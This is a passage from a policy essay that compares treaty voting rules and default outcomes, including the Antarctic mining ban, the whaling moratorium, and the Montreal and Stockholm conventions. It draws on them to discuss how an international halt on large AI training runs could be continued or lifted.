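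During the first term, which ends in 2037, the Arctic parties decide matters of substance by consensus, including whether to adopt interim rules for commercial fishing, so any one party can prevent the others from opening the area under joint rules. One party can also end the whole agreement in 2037 by objecting to its extension. No party has used this right yet, so its effect on bargaining is unknown.

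The third is the WTO's rule for dispute rulings, known as reverse consensus. Before 1995, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. The European Community used this to block two rulings against its banana import rules. Since 1995, members must adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one side appeals or all of them agree to reject it. Rejection would require the winner's agreement, and it has never happened. The rule does not apply to appointing appeal judges, so the American block on appointments can still leave an appealed ruling without effect.

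| Measure | If members do nothing | What one member can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended UN sanctions | They continue | Keep them in force, if it is a permanent member |
| WTO duty moratorium | It expires | End it by refusing to renew it |
| Central Arctic fisheries agreement, after 2037 | It continues for five years | End it by objecting |
| WTO dispute ruling, without an appeal | Members adopt it | Secure its adoption by refusing to reject it |

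Reverse consensus could work in either direction for an AI halt. If a technical body's recommendation to lift the halt took effect unless every government rejected it, any government that wanted to resume development could ensure that it passed. If the body recommended keeping the halt, any cautious government could do the same. In both cases, the body that wrote the recommendation would hold most of the power. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, uses a milder version in which it takes two-thirds of its council to reject a mining plan that its experts recommend.

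### Which default would suit a halt?

Continuing a halt by default risks needless delay, while letting it lapse risks resuming development too early. If resuming too early is much worse, the halt should continue. A halt can also lapse for reasons unrelated to AI. The chair in Yaoundé said that ministers "ran out of time", according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). An election, a war or a tariff dispute could stop governments from renewing a halt that most of them still wanted.

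The main argument for an end date is that it may persuade governments to join. A government that fears being trapped for decades by a rival's veto might accept a fixed period, such as Finke's five-year term. An end date also forces governments to look at the evidence again. But Finke warns that everyone with a stake in the outcome could coordinate their lobbying around the expiry date.

The default also affects who has to make concessions. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) models a case in which one side makes a proposal and the other must either accept it or live with the default. The worse the default is for the responding side, the more the proposer can get.

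Suppose a cautious government's ideal threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and it minds each factor of ten above or below that equally. A government eager to resume development proposes a new threshold. If refusal leaves the threshold at 10²⁴, the cautious government will accept nothing above 10²⁶. If refusal ends the halt, and laboratories would then train at 10²⁸, it will accept almost anything up to 10²⁸. A halt that lapses unless renewed also lets a government with blocking power demand concessions for its consent at every renewal, rather than only once, when others want to end a continuing halt.

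Negotiators might try an intermediate default, in which the halt continues after a failed vote but with a slightly higher compute threshold. Neither side could then get everything it wanted by blocking. If the increases were small, developers might learn something from each one before the next. But if the threshold doubled each year without agreement, it would rise from 10²⁴ to just over 10²⁷ FLOP in ten years, whether or not anyone had shown that training at that scale was safe. A government that wanted to resume development could bring this about by rejecting every other proposal.

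Better algorithms would make the rise steeper. If they halved the computation needed for a given result each year, then after five years a run at a fixed threshold would achieve what once took 32 times as much computation. If the threshold also doubled each year, the factor would be 1,024. Even a fixed threshold is therefore an intermediate default, because it lets the results of permitted runs improve as algorithms do.

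Lowering the voting quota over time seems safer than raising the threshold. Lifting the halt might take 13 of 15 votes for the first five years, 11 for the next five and nine after that. A small group would gradually lose its power to block, but the threshold would still rise only if a majority voted for it. This schedule would be a mistake if a growing stock of chips made a restart more dangerous each year.

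States could also agree that, once the halt has been relaxed, a deadlocked vote would restore the restrictions. When the Security Council agreed in 2015 to lift its sanctions on Iran as part of a nuclear deal, it included a "snapback". If a participant in the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief won only four votes, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed that they were legally back in force.

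A similar clause would let governments raise the training threshold provisionally. The old limit would return if one government reported a serious danger and the others could not agree to keep the new one. A state might be more willing to vote for a relaxation that it could later reverse alone. But laboratories would have a strong incentive to finish their largest runs before anyone objected.

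## What would it take to lift the Antarctic mining ban?

The ban on mining in Antarctica continues until states agree to end it. The 1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol, imposes the ban and sets out in unusual detail how states could end it. Article 7 states the ban in one sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." Article 25 contains the rules for changing it (Centre for International Law, *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, 1991).

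Only 29 of the 58 parties to the 1959 Antarctic Treaty have a vote on Antarctic matters, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026). These consultative parties have that right because they founded the system or carry out substantial research on the continent.

### Before 2048

The parties can amend the Protocol at any time by the procedure in the Antarctic Treaty. All 29 consultative parties must agree to a change, and it takes effect only when all have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block a change at the meeting, or later by not ratifying it. Unanimity is hard to reach even on minor matters. At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins, although a very large majority supported it, according to Jiji Press in *La Conférence internationale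 sur l’Antarctique s’achève sur de nombreux désaccords*.

Even if states agree to end the ban, it continues under Article 25(5) unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force. This regime must include an agreed way to determine whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions. It must also protect the interests of the seven states that claim Antarctic territory and of the states that don't recognise those claims.

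### From 2048

The Protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998. Once 50 years have passed, the parties must hold a review conference as soon as practicable, but only if at least one consultative party requests it.

The conference can adopt a change only if a majority of the Protocol's parties vote for it, including three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change then enters into force once three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all of the 1991 states.

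Any proposal to change the mining ban must include the new mining regime, so the conference cannot lift the ban and leave the rules for later. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this regime as needing consensus. But Article 25 sets no separate voting threshold for the regime, and since it would be part of the amendment, the same votes would presumably pass both.

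### The 26 original states

The official record in *Protection of the Antarctic Environment* lists 26 consultative parties by name as of October 1991. Adopting a change requires votes from three-quarters of them, which rounds up to 20, so any seven can block it.

A change would also need a majority of all parties. The Protocol had 42 parties in 2024, so it would need 22 votes, from the 20 original states and at least two others. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* describes this as a majority of the consultative parties, but the Protocol defines "the Parties" as all the states that have joined it. If only the 29 consultative parties counted, 20 original states would already be a majority and the requirement would have no effect.

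After adoption, the change can enter into force only if all 26 original states ratify it, so any one of them can stop it. Three-quarters of the consultative parties must also ratify, but this quota has no effect at present because three-quarters of 29 is 22, fewer than the 26 already required. The quota would matter only if there were at least 35 consultative parties. Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic, which gained decision rights after 1991, can each block a change today but could not block one adopted at a review conference.

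| Support among the 26 original states | Result |
|---|---|
| 19 vote for the change | Not adopted, and the ban continues |
| 20 vote for it, with at least two other parties | Adopted, but not yet in force |
| 25 ratify it | The ban continues, but parties may leave after three years |
| All 26 ratify it | The new mining regime replaces the ban |

Suppose each of the 26 original states has a 90% chance of supporting a change, independently of the others, and would ratify whatever it voted for. If enough other parties agree, there is a 99% chance that the conference adopts the change, but only a 6% chance that all 26 states ratify it. In about 92% of cases, a large majority votes to lift the ban but cannot do so because at least one original state does not ratify the change.

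### The exit clause

Under Article 25(5)(b), if an adopted change to the mining ban has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice of withdrawal from the Protocol. The withdrawal takes effect two years later. Even if a conference adopted a change in January 2048, no party could leave this way before January 2053.

A state that left the Protocol would no longer be bound by any of its rules, including those on waste, pollution and wildlife. It would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty, which doesn't regulate mining. It could therefore end up with fewer environmental duties than it would have had under the proposed mining regime.

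The withdrawal clause weakens the position of a state that refuses to ratify. At first, its refusal keeps the ban in place for everyone. Three years later, other states can start leaving, and the choice may be between mining under the agreed rules and mining without them. A government that dislikes both might then ratify the rules because the default outcome has changed, much as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

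A state that wants to mine cannot use this exit on its own, because the exit requires an adopted amendment. Any seven of the original states can block adoption by voting against every proposal.

The exit could also open because governments are slow to ratify. All 26 original states had to ratify the Protocol itself, and they took more than six years, although they had adopted it by consensus. Sweden ratified it in March 1994 and Uruguay in January 1995, according to the United Nations treaty record. Australia had to pass legislation first. An annex on protected areas, adopted in October 1991, took effect only in May 2002.

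Another annex, on liability for environmental emergencies, dates from 2005 and needs the approval of every state that was then a consultative party. Twenty years later, nine had not approved it, including the United States, China, India and Japan, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025). Given this record, a three-year deadline would probably expire before all 26 governments ratified, even if they all intended to.

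### Does the ban expire in 2048?

The ban has no expiry date, although it is often said to expire in 2048. If nobody asks for a review conference, or the conference does not adopt a change, the ban continues. The Australian Antarctic Program traces the idea of a "50-year ban" to a misreading of the review provisions.

The mistaken belief that the mining ban lasts only 50 years dates from the Protocol's signing. Reuters reported that the signatories had banned mining "for the next 50 years" in the Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991). President George H. W. Bush described the ban correctly four months later, when he sent the Protocol to the Senate. He called it indefinite and explained that, for at least 50 years, the consultative parties could change it only by unanimous agreement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992).

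The parties have tried more than once to correct the mistaken belief that the ban expires in 2048. In 2016 they passed a resolution noting that the Protocol does not expire that year (Australian Antarctic Program, *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*). They reaffirmed the ban in Helsinki in 2023, and the American embassy told Daily Maverick (2024) that it does not expire in 2048 "or any other year".

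The Antarctic Treaty has a similar date. Since 1991, any consultative party has been able to call a conference to review the treaty, and none appears to have done so. *Polar Prospects*, a 1989 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said the date was probably less significant than some had suggested, "but perceptions are important". Companies might likewise treat a review date in a halt treaty as an expiry date, so a halt treaty that includes one should state next to it that the halt continues afterwards.

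### How the exit clause came about

The Protocol replaced an agreement that would have allowed mining. In June 1988, after six years of negotiation, 33 states agreed on a convention with rules for prospecting, exploration and development. *Death of a Treaty* (Waller, 1989) explains that the convention could take effect only if 16 states ratified it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven states with territorial claims. Any one of those nine could therefore block it.

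On 22 May 1989 Bob Hawke, the prime minister of Australia, which has one of the claims, announced that his country would not sign the convention and would seek a ban on mining instead. He went against the advice of officials, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*. France, another claimant, joined the proposal in August. The convention never entered into force. Jackson (2023), in a history of the episode, writes that blocking the convention seemed simple, but rebuilding consensus around a ban was far more complicated and took two years of intense negotiation.

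By the end of April 1991 the negotiators had a draft, which they planned to sign on 23 June, the 30th anniversary of the Antarctic Treaty's entry into force. The United States then asked for more time, although the other 25 voting members were ready to sign (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*). The British minister Tristan Garel-Jones told Parliament that the Americans wanted to reconsider the procedure for amending the ban (Hansard (1991)). Senator Al Gore, a critic of the president, claimed in a floor statement published by Vote Smart that American negotiators had gone to Madrid that spring with instructions to seek a temporary ban of perhaps 20 or 30 years.

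The United States was concerned that one state could keep the ban in place forever. The compromise still required all 26 original states to ratify a change, but let the others withdraw if one of them did not. Bush accepted it on 3 July, saying that it protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). The parties adopted the Protocol by consensus on 4 October.

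Because the United States could block the treaty, it was able to get an easier exit from it. The other governments probably gave up little, since no country could use the exit for at least 55 years. A government asked to join an AI halt might make the same demand, but it would want a much shorter wait.

### What carries over to an AI halt

A halt treaty could also separate the vote to lift the halt from the decision's entry into force, with a different threshold for each. Under the MIRI agreement, the consent of the United States and China both approves the decision and brings it into force. Requiring some months between the two steps would let governments review the evidence again before any laboratory started training.

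Giving vetoes only to a fixed list of original states would let a body like the MIRI agreement's council add members without adding vetoes. But such a list can go out of date. Lifting the mining ban requires Uruguay's ratification but not Ukraine's, only because Uruguay had decision rights in 1991 and Ukraine did not. An AI agreement could have the same problem, since the states with the most compute in 20 years may not be its original signatories.

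The requirement for a replacement regime may be the most useful part to copy. A treaty could keep the training threshold where it is until a system for licensing and inspecting larger runs is in force. Governments can check that condition more easily than whether training is safe. It would also be binding, unlike the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest. But a weak licensing system would also satisfy it, so the treaty would have to specify what the system must contain. The 1988 convention took six years to negotiate, so governments would need to start writing the licensing rules early in the halt to avoid needless delay.

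Unlike an ordinary right of withdrawal, the exit clause can be used only after a large majority has voted for a change that then fails to take effect. In a halt, a similar clause would give a frustrated majority an alternative to cheating, without letting one impatient government leave whenever it liked. But the risks would be much greater than under the Protocol, where a departing state might pollute part of Antarctica. A state that left a halt could put everyone in danger, and it would be training AI without the safeguards in the blocked proposal.

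A halt agreement would also need to allow for slow ratification, because a short deadline could let countries withdraw before legislatures had voted. The Protocol has a faster procedure for some of its technical rules, such as those on environmental assessment. Unless a meeting decides otherwise, an amendment to these rules takes effect after a year if no consultative party objects or asks for more time. Under a halt, this procedure might suit changes to inspection methods better than increases in the training threshold.

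The mining ban is weaker evidence on whether such rules would survive commercial pressure, because nobody was mining in Antarctica in 1991. Jackson writes that no minerals there were known to be worth mining when states agreed the 1988 rules. Waller cites an estimate of up to 45 billion barrels of oil off western Antarctica, but also a 1979 report that ice, deep water and transport would make it too expensive to extract. An AI halt would interrupt an industry that already earns tens of billions of dollars a year, and its companies would have reason to push for an end to the halt from the first day.

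No conference has yet voted on lifting the mining ban, so the rules that protect it are untested. Pressure to lift it could grow before 2048. Daily Maverick reports that Russia claims credit for most of the marine surveys of East Antarctica, which may hold 70 billion tons of oil and gas.

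## Why has the ban on commercial whaling never been lifted?

Whaling was an established industry when the members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted in 1982 to suspend it, whereas nobody was mining in Antarctica when states banned mining there. The IWC's members promised to review their decision by 1990. The Commission's scientists then devised a way to set safe catch limits, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. More than 30 years later, the commercial catch limit for every stock of whales is still zero.

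### Three-quarters to adopt, three-quarters to lift

Under the *1946 Whaling Convention*, each member government has one vote, and abstentions don't count. A simple majority of those voting decides most matters, but changing the Schedule, the binding rules that contain the catch limits, takes three-quarters.

The ban passed in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. It needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, so it would have failed if two supporters had voted against it. Paragraph 10(e), printed in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule*, set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 and 1986 seasons "and thereafter". The Commission would keep the limits under review "based upon the best scientific advice", assess their effects by 1990 at the latest and "consider modification".

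The word "thereafter" made the ban continue by default. If the ban had covered a fixed number of seasons, its supporters would have needed three-quarters of the votes again to renew it. Instead, its opponents need three-quarters to set any limit above zero, and just over a quarter of the votes can stop them. The 1990 deadline gave the opponents little help because it obliged the Commission only to consider a change, and the paragraph set no consequence for missing the date.

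### How the scientists would set a catch limit

The Commission's older rules for setting catch limits had failed to prevent overhunting. Its Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing a replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*. The procedure calculates how many baleen whales (the large filter-feeding species) hunters could safely take from a given stock. It needs only past catch records and survey estimates of current whale numbers, with the estimates' margins of error.

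The calculation uses a simple model of a whale population. P is the present number of whales, D is that number as a share of the number before whaling began, and μ measures how fast the stock can grow. For any set of values, the annual limit is

3μ(D − 0.54)P

or zero if the stock is at or below 54% of its original size. Take a stock of 10,000 whales with μ at 1%. If that is 80% of the original number, the limit is 78 whales a year. If it is 60%, the limit is 18.

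Nobody knows the true values, so the procedure tries many combinations and gives more weight to those that fit the surveys. It then sets the catch limit slightly below the middle of the resulting range. If governments stop surveying a stock, the procedure phases out the catch, so states that want to hunt have to keep surveying it.

A test on real whales would have taken decades, so the scientists simulated whale populations on a computer and used competing procedures to set catches over 100 simulated years. Each procedure relied on imperfect survey figures instead of the true number of whales. In some trials the surveys overstated the stock by half, in others the records missed half of the past catch, and in others the number of whales the ocean could support gradually fell. The scientists wanted a procedure that avoided serious depletion even when its information was wrong.

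The United States also obtained an independent review of the central calculation, and NOAA's *Whaling* (1994) announced the review that January. The Scientific Committee agreed that it had dealt with the concerns arising from the review.

In 1993 the Committee unanimously recommended the procedure, but the Commission did not adopt it, and the Committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure a year later. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) says that the procedure completes the main scientific part of the work, but that nobody should use it until the rest of a wider management scheme is in the Schedule. It adds that nothing in the resolution authorises whaling contrary to the ban. The Commission needed only a simple majority to accept the procedure, but would need three-quarters to put it into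 use.

### The dispute over inspection

According to the 1994 resolution, members still had to agree on how to inspect and observe whaling, keep total catches within the limits, and cooperate on surveys. They then had to write the whole scheme into the Schedule.

The Commission had good reason to insist on inspection, because it had just learned that the Soviet Union had failed to report many of its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. A careful formula for setting catch limits is of little use if whalers secretly exceed them. But the members could not agree on how many international observers to put on ships, who would pay for them, whether to trace whale meat through markets, or whether completing the scheme should end the ban. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) shows that the inspection system, the controls on total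 catches and the entry in the Schedule were still unfinished. By 2007 the Commission recognised that the talks had reached an impasse.

Tying the end of the ban to an inspection scheme made agreement on the scheme harder. Governments that opposed whaling had little reason to accept any scheme, because a finished one would remove the main formal obstacle to lifting the ban. Whaling governments had reason to want the cheapest scheme they could get. The Antarctic requirement for a replacement mining regime could cause the same problem, because states that want to keep the mining ban can refuse every draft.

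A broader compromise that would have allowed limited hunts in return for tighter international control failed in 2010. Japan had agreed to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales to 200 over ten years, but others wanted a date for ending the Antarctic hunt, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). After nearly three years of discussion and two days of secret talks in Agadir, Morocco, the chief American delegate said "we are at an impasse". Anti-whaling groups called the collapse a success because the ban stayed in place, the Taipei Times (2010) reported.

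### Opposition to whaling itself

By then many governments no longer based their position mainly on the number of whales. Australia had a policy against all commercial whaling. The British government still calls the practice "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* (2026), an objection that applies however large whale stocks are.

The votes since 1982 show how far each side has been from three-quarters.

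| Year | Proposal | For–against–abstaining | Share in favour | Quota | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial limits at zero | 25–7–5 | 78% | Three-quarters | Adopted |
| 2004 | Allow 2,914 Antarctic minke whales and end the Southern Ocean Sanctuary | 19–30–2 | 39% | Three-quarters | Failed |
| 2006 | Declare the ban "no longer necessary" | 33–32 | 51% | Simple majority | Adopted |
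| 2018 | Reaffirm the ban | 40–27–4 | 60% | Simple majority | Adopted |
| 2018 | Japan's package to resume whaling | 27–41–2 | 40% | Three-quarters | Failed |
| 2018 | Renew and revise limits for aboriginal hunts | 58–7–5 | 89% | Three-quarters | Adopted |
| 2024 | Create a South Atlantic sanctuary | 40–14 | 74% | Three-quarters | Failed |

The International Whaling Commission's *2004 Annual Meeting* (2004) gives the 2004 figures, and a campaign release, Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, gives the vote count for the 2006 declaration. The declaration could not change the catch limits. That required amending the Schedule, which would have taken 49 votes, 16 more than the declaration got. The majority was also fragile, since members at the same meeting rejected Japan's request to let coastal communities take 150 minke whales a year.

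Japan made its most ambitious attempt to lift the ban at Florianópolis, Brazil, in September 2018. It proposed a new committee to recommend catch limits for stocks the scientists had found healthy, and it wanted to let a simple majority change the Schedule in future. India suggested two-thirds as a compromise. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that opponents called the package a return to commercial whaling and said that the new committee would entrench members' differences and that a simple majority rule went against the democratic nature of the negotiations. Japan needed 51 of the 68 votes cast and got 27.

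Japan would have lost the 2018 vote even under a simple majority, so the three-quarters rule did not decide it. More importantly, neither side had enough votes to change whichever rule was already in place. The day before, 60% of those voting had reaffirmed the ban, but adopting it anew would have required 75%, so it would probably have lapsed if it had needed renewal that year.

In 2024, 14 countries were enough to block a South Atlantic whale sanctuary that 40 countries supported, Stanway reports in *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting*. Two more votes in favour would have passed it. The voting threshold that keeps whaling states from lifting the ban also lets them and their allies block new protection for whales.

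### Recruiting new voters

Any state can join the Commission, even one without a coast or a whaling ship. Membership grew from about 15 in the early 1970s to nearly 40 by 1982, partly because opponents of whaling encouraged sympathetic governments to join. Japan later sought allies in the Caribbean, West Africa and the Pacific, while anti-whaling governments encouraged more European states to join, and the Commission now has 89 members.

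Under a three-quarters rule, recruitment favours the side that wants to keep the default. It takes three votes for a change to offset each vote against it, so Japan had to recruit three countries for every one its opponents recruited.

Critics say Japan bought its support with aid. *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a July 2026 press release from the campaign group OceanCare, reports that when the country's IWC commissioner, Daven Joseph, was asked about this in 2024, he cited more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?" The release also describes a poll in which 68% of people in Antigua and Barbuda did not know their government supported commercial whaling, and 64% opposed it. The aid suggests that Japan paid for votes but does not prove it. A small fishing country might also support whaling because it fears that rules against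 hunting plentiful whales could one day extend to fish.

Absences and suspensions also affect the outcome, because the required majority is a share of the votes cast. In 2018, the Commission had suspended the voting rights of 16 of its 89 members over unpaid contributions, and 14 members did not attend that year's meeting.

### Three ways to keep whaling

Norway, Iceland and Japan hunt whales commercially, although the Commission has never lifted the ban. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union formally objected after the 1982 vote, and the convention exempts a government that objects in time. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 with a catch of 157 minke whales, according to the campaign group EIA, and sets its own catch limits.

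Iceland did not object to the ban, but it left the Commission in 1992. In 2001 it tried to rejoin with a reservation that would exempt it. Members voted 19 to 0 against accepting the reservation, with three abstentions, and another 16 refused to take part because they thought the vote was illegal, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001). Iceland rejoined with its reservation in 2002 and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

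Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to revoke its access to American fishing grounds, Statista reports. It then hunted under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows, and killed 17,637 whales this way between 1987 and 2019. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the scientific aims of Japan's Antarctic programme did not justify the number of whales it took. After its defeat at Florianópolis, Japan left the Commission in 2019. It gave up hunting in the Antarctic and began commercial whaling in its own waters.

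These exits greatly weakened the ban as a universal rule, but they weakened its protection of whales much less. Stanway reports that the three countries caught 825 whales in 2023, compared with nearly 70,000 a year worldwide in the 1960s.

The latest Commission meeting, in Hobart from 27 September to 2 October 2026, left the ban unchanged. Antigua and Barbuda, Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that included a way to resume commercial hunting. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). The proposed South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed again, this time by four votes, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Greenpeace complained that two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, had not attended, though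 their votes would not have been enough to pass it.

Commercial whaling may shrink further without a decision by the Commission. Iceland cancelled its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because of weak demand, but resumed whaling in June 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). Iceland's government plans to introduce a bill next spring that could end the industry permanently.

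### A broken bargain, or a change of purpose?

Opponents of the ban say the Commission kept changing the conditions. The 1946 convention aims to conserve whales to allow the "orderly development of the whaling industry", and members have never removed that aim. Whaling states accepted that science would guide the review. When the scientists produced a method, the other members asked for an inspection scheme. After talks on that scheme failed, many of them said they opposed whaling in any case. At Florianópolis, Liberia complained of blind adherence to a measure that was supposed to be temporary, and Iceland asked why members treated whales differently from other animals.

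Supporters of the ban answer that a commission of governments can change its aims as its members' values change. New Zealand argued that the Commission was doing its job, since it had set catch limits, at zero. The 2018 declaration that reaffirmed the ban also made the Commission responsible for restoring whale populations to their pre-industrial levels, a far more demanding goal than keeping a stock large enough to hunt. Many species remain well below those levels. *Whales at a Crossroads* (2026), by the British conservation charity ORCA, credits the ban with giving some populations a chance to begin recovering.

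The text favors the ban's supporters, because paragraph 10(e) committed the Commission only to considering a change. But the ban's opponents have a fair complaint about the process. The Commission asked its scientists how to set safe catches, accepted their answer and has never used it. Some governments would have voted against commercial whaling whatever the scientists found, and Japan might have left sooner if those governments had said so in 1982.

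### What an AI agreement would need to say

The whaling scientists were unanimous, had tested their method against bad data and had won formal acceptance of it, yet no catch limit changed. A technical finding does not lift a ban unless the agreement sets out what must follow from it. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "broad scientific consensus" on safety, which the Commission arguably had about its catch limits in 1993. An AI treaty would need to specify which finding counts, how far the training threshold may then rise, and what happens if governments miss a deadline for acting on the finding.

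For aboriginal hunts, the Commission has tied the renewal of catch limits to scientific advice. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Denmark, and St. Vincent and the Grenadines proposed that their communities' limits renew automatically every six years if the scientists advised that circumstances had not changed significantly and that the hunt would not harm the stock. Several Latin American governments objected, so the sponsors added safeguards, and the proposal passed 58 to 7. Agreement was easier because these hunts were small and already lawful, but the members who accepted the rule included governments with opposed views on whaling.

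Lifting a ban fully automatically would be riskier for AI than for whaling. If the whaling procedure set a catch limit too high, later surveys would probably reveal the mistake while there was still time to lower it. Governments might not have time to correct a mistake after a dangerous training run.

The Commission required a three-quarters majority both before and after its scientists had done their work. A safer rule would lower the quota after a favourable technical finding. In the earlier example of a 15-member council, raising the probability that training is safe from 10% to 90% reduced the best quota from 12 votes to 9. A treaty could therefore require 12 votes to lift the halt without such a finding and 9 with one. It could also require a vote within six months of the finding.

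The treaty should also state which reasons for keeping the halt are legitimate. Governments that joined because they feared losing control of AI might later oppose superintelligence because of unemployment or the concentration of power, even if researchers had shown that people could control it. Those may be good reasons to continue the halt, but a government that joins on the understanding that it will end once training is safe should know beforehand whether other members could prolong it for those reasons.

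## Should a majority decision bind the states that voted against it?

Norway could keep whaling commercially because the whaling convention exempts a government that objects to a decision by the deadline. Other treaties give an outvoted government less freedom, or none. An exemption helps a government that wants to continue something the majority has banned, but it does little for a state outvoted on lifting a halt, which fears what the majority has just permitted others to do.

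### Three ways to change a limit

States traditionally change a treaty limit by formal amendment, which usually binds only the states that ratify it. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, is typical. If consensus fails, three-quarters of the parties voting can adopt an amendment. But according to *Amendments*, a guide from the convention's secretariat, the amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of all parties have accepted it, and then only "for the Parties having accepted it".

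Some treaties let a majority adjust a limit already in the treaty. The adjustment binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, so it is quicker than an amendment. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best-known example.

Adoption by majority with an opt-out falls between these two. A change adopted this way binds every party except those that object within a set period, so a government that does nothing has accepted it. Shipping rules work similarly but add a test based on tonnage.

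### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets the parties change how much of each listed chemical they may produce or consume. They must base the change on the protocol's regular assessments, and the secretariat must send them the proposal at least six months before the meeting. They first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change "as a last resort", provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The decision is "binding on all Parties", including those that voted against the change, and takes effect six months after the UN notifies them unless it sets another date.

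The original text instead required the two-thirds to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A later amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced that test with the two majorities. The protocol now has roughly 150 developing and 50 other parties. If all of them voted, a two-thirds majority would take 134 votes, at least 84 of them from developing countries. That is more than half of the developing countries, so requiring a separate majority of them would have no effect. Requiring a majority of the other group would let 25 of its 50 members block a change that everyone else supported.

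The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, apparently by consensus each time. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the decisions but not how the parties reached them. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged objectors to compromise. But it is unclear whether a large country would obey an adjustment it had voted against.

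Almost all the adjustments tightened the limits, though the procedure can also loosen them. The 1987 text required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. After two rounds of adjustments, they had to cut it by 75% in 1994 and to zero in 1996, apart from essential uses. The 2018 adjustment loosened the limits slightly by widening the uses for which developed countries could still consume a limited amount of HCFCs, a weaker group of ozone-destroying chemicals.

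Adjustments take effect quickly by treaty standards. The parties adopted one set on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). At their 1997 meeting, they adopted adjustments and a formal amendment. The adjustments were in force by mid-1998, but the amendment took effect only in November 1999, and only for the states that had ratified it.

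Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment rather than an adjustment by majority vote, so governments knew when they joined which chemicals the others could later restrict without their consent. Similarly, a halt treaty could let a majority move the training threshold but require ratification for, say, a ban on a new kind of research.

### Opting out of a chemical ban

The Stockholm Convention lets parties opt out of additions to its lists of banned and restricted chemicals. After the parties list a chemical, by consensus or a three-quarters vote, any party that is "unable to accept" the listing has a year to notify the UN, as the notice *Amendment to Annex A* (2022) explains. The party can withdraw its objection later. A state can also declare when it joins that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies them.

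The United Nations' official record, *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, names 18 of the treaty's 186 parties as having such a declaration, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia. These states can take years to ratify new listings. The UN notified the parties of a group of listings in August 2009. China ratified them in December 2013, and India accepted some of them in December 2020, more than 11 years after the notice.

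Ordinary opt-outs have been less common and mostly temporary. In 2014 the European Union opted out of the listing of HBCDD, a flame retardant used in building insulation, because its own legislation temporarily conflicted with the ban. It accepted the listing in April 2016. New Zealand took more than six years to accept the 2009 listings. But according to the UN's record, parties have withdrawn every opt-out they filed before 2023, which suggests that governments use them mainly to gain time. Opt-outs may be becoming more common. Six parties, including the European Union and the United Kingdom, opted out of the listing of UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, five of them in the last eight days before the February 2025 deadline.

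Changes to the convention's criteria for choosing chemicals need consensus and bind every party, with no opt-out. This makes sense, because one country can permit a chemical that others ban, but the parties cannot run a single screening process under two sets of criteria. Raising a training threshold is more like changing the criteria, since it affects every party, including those that reject it.

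### Approval by silence

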